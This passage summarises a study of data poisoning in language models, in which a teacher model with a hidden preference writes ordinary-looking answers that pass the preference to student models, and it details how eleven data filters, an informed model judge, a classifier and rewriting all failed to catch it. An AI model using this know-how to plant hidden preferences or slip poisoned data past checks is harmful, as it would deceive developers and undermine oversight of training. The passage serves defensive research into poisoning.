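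*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that does work across different models. A teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every answer that visibly expressed the preference, but student models trained on the rest still acquired it. One remaining example converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°", which any legitimate contributor might have written.

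Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defences that act on the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset. Its strongest version used answers that the same teacher model had generated without the hidden preference, which is about the best reference a defender could have. Another used a language-model judge that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. The judge's failure is not very surprising, because the researchers had already used the same model to remove suspicious answers when they built the dataset.

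They also trained a classifier on labeled examples of clean data and of poison for four targets. It picked the correct category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so individual answers contained very little evidence of poisoning. Even having a different model rewrite every answer did not reliably remove the preference.

In most of these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so filters that need most examples to be legitimate, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, were unlikely to work. The word-frequency filter and the judge did not need this, so their failures are stronger evidence against filtering.

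Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this attack depended on the poison's share of the data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000. An inverted filter could therefore do real harm, because it would raise the poison's share and probably strengthen the attack.
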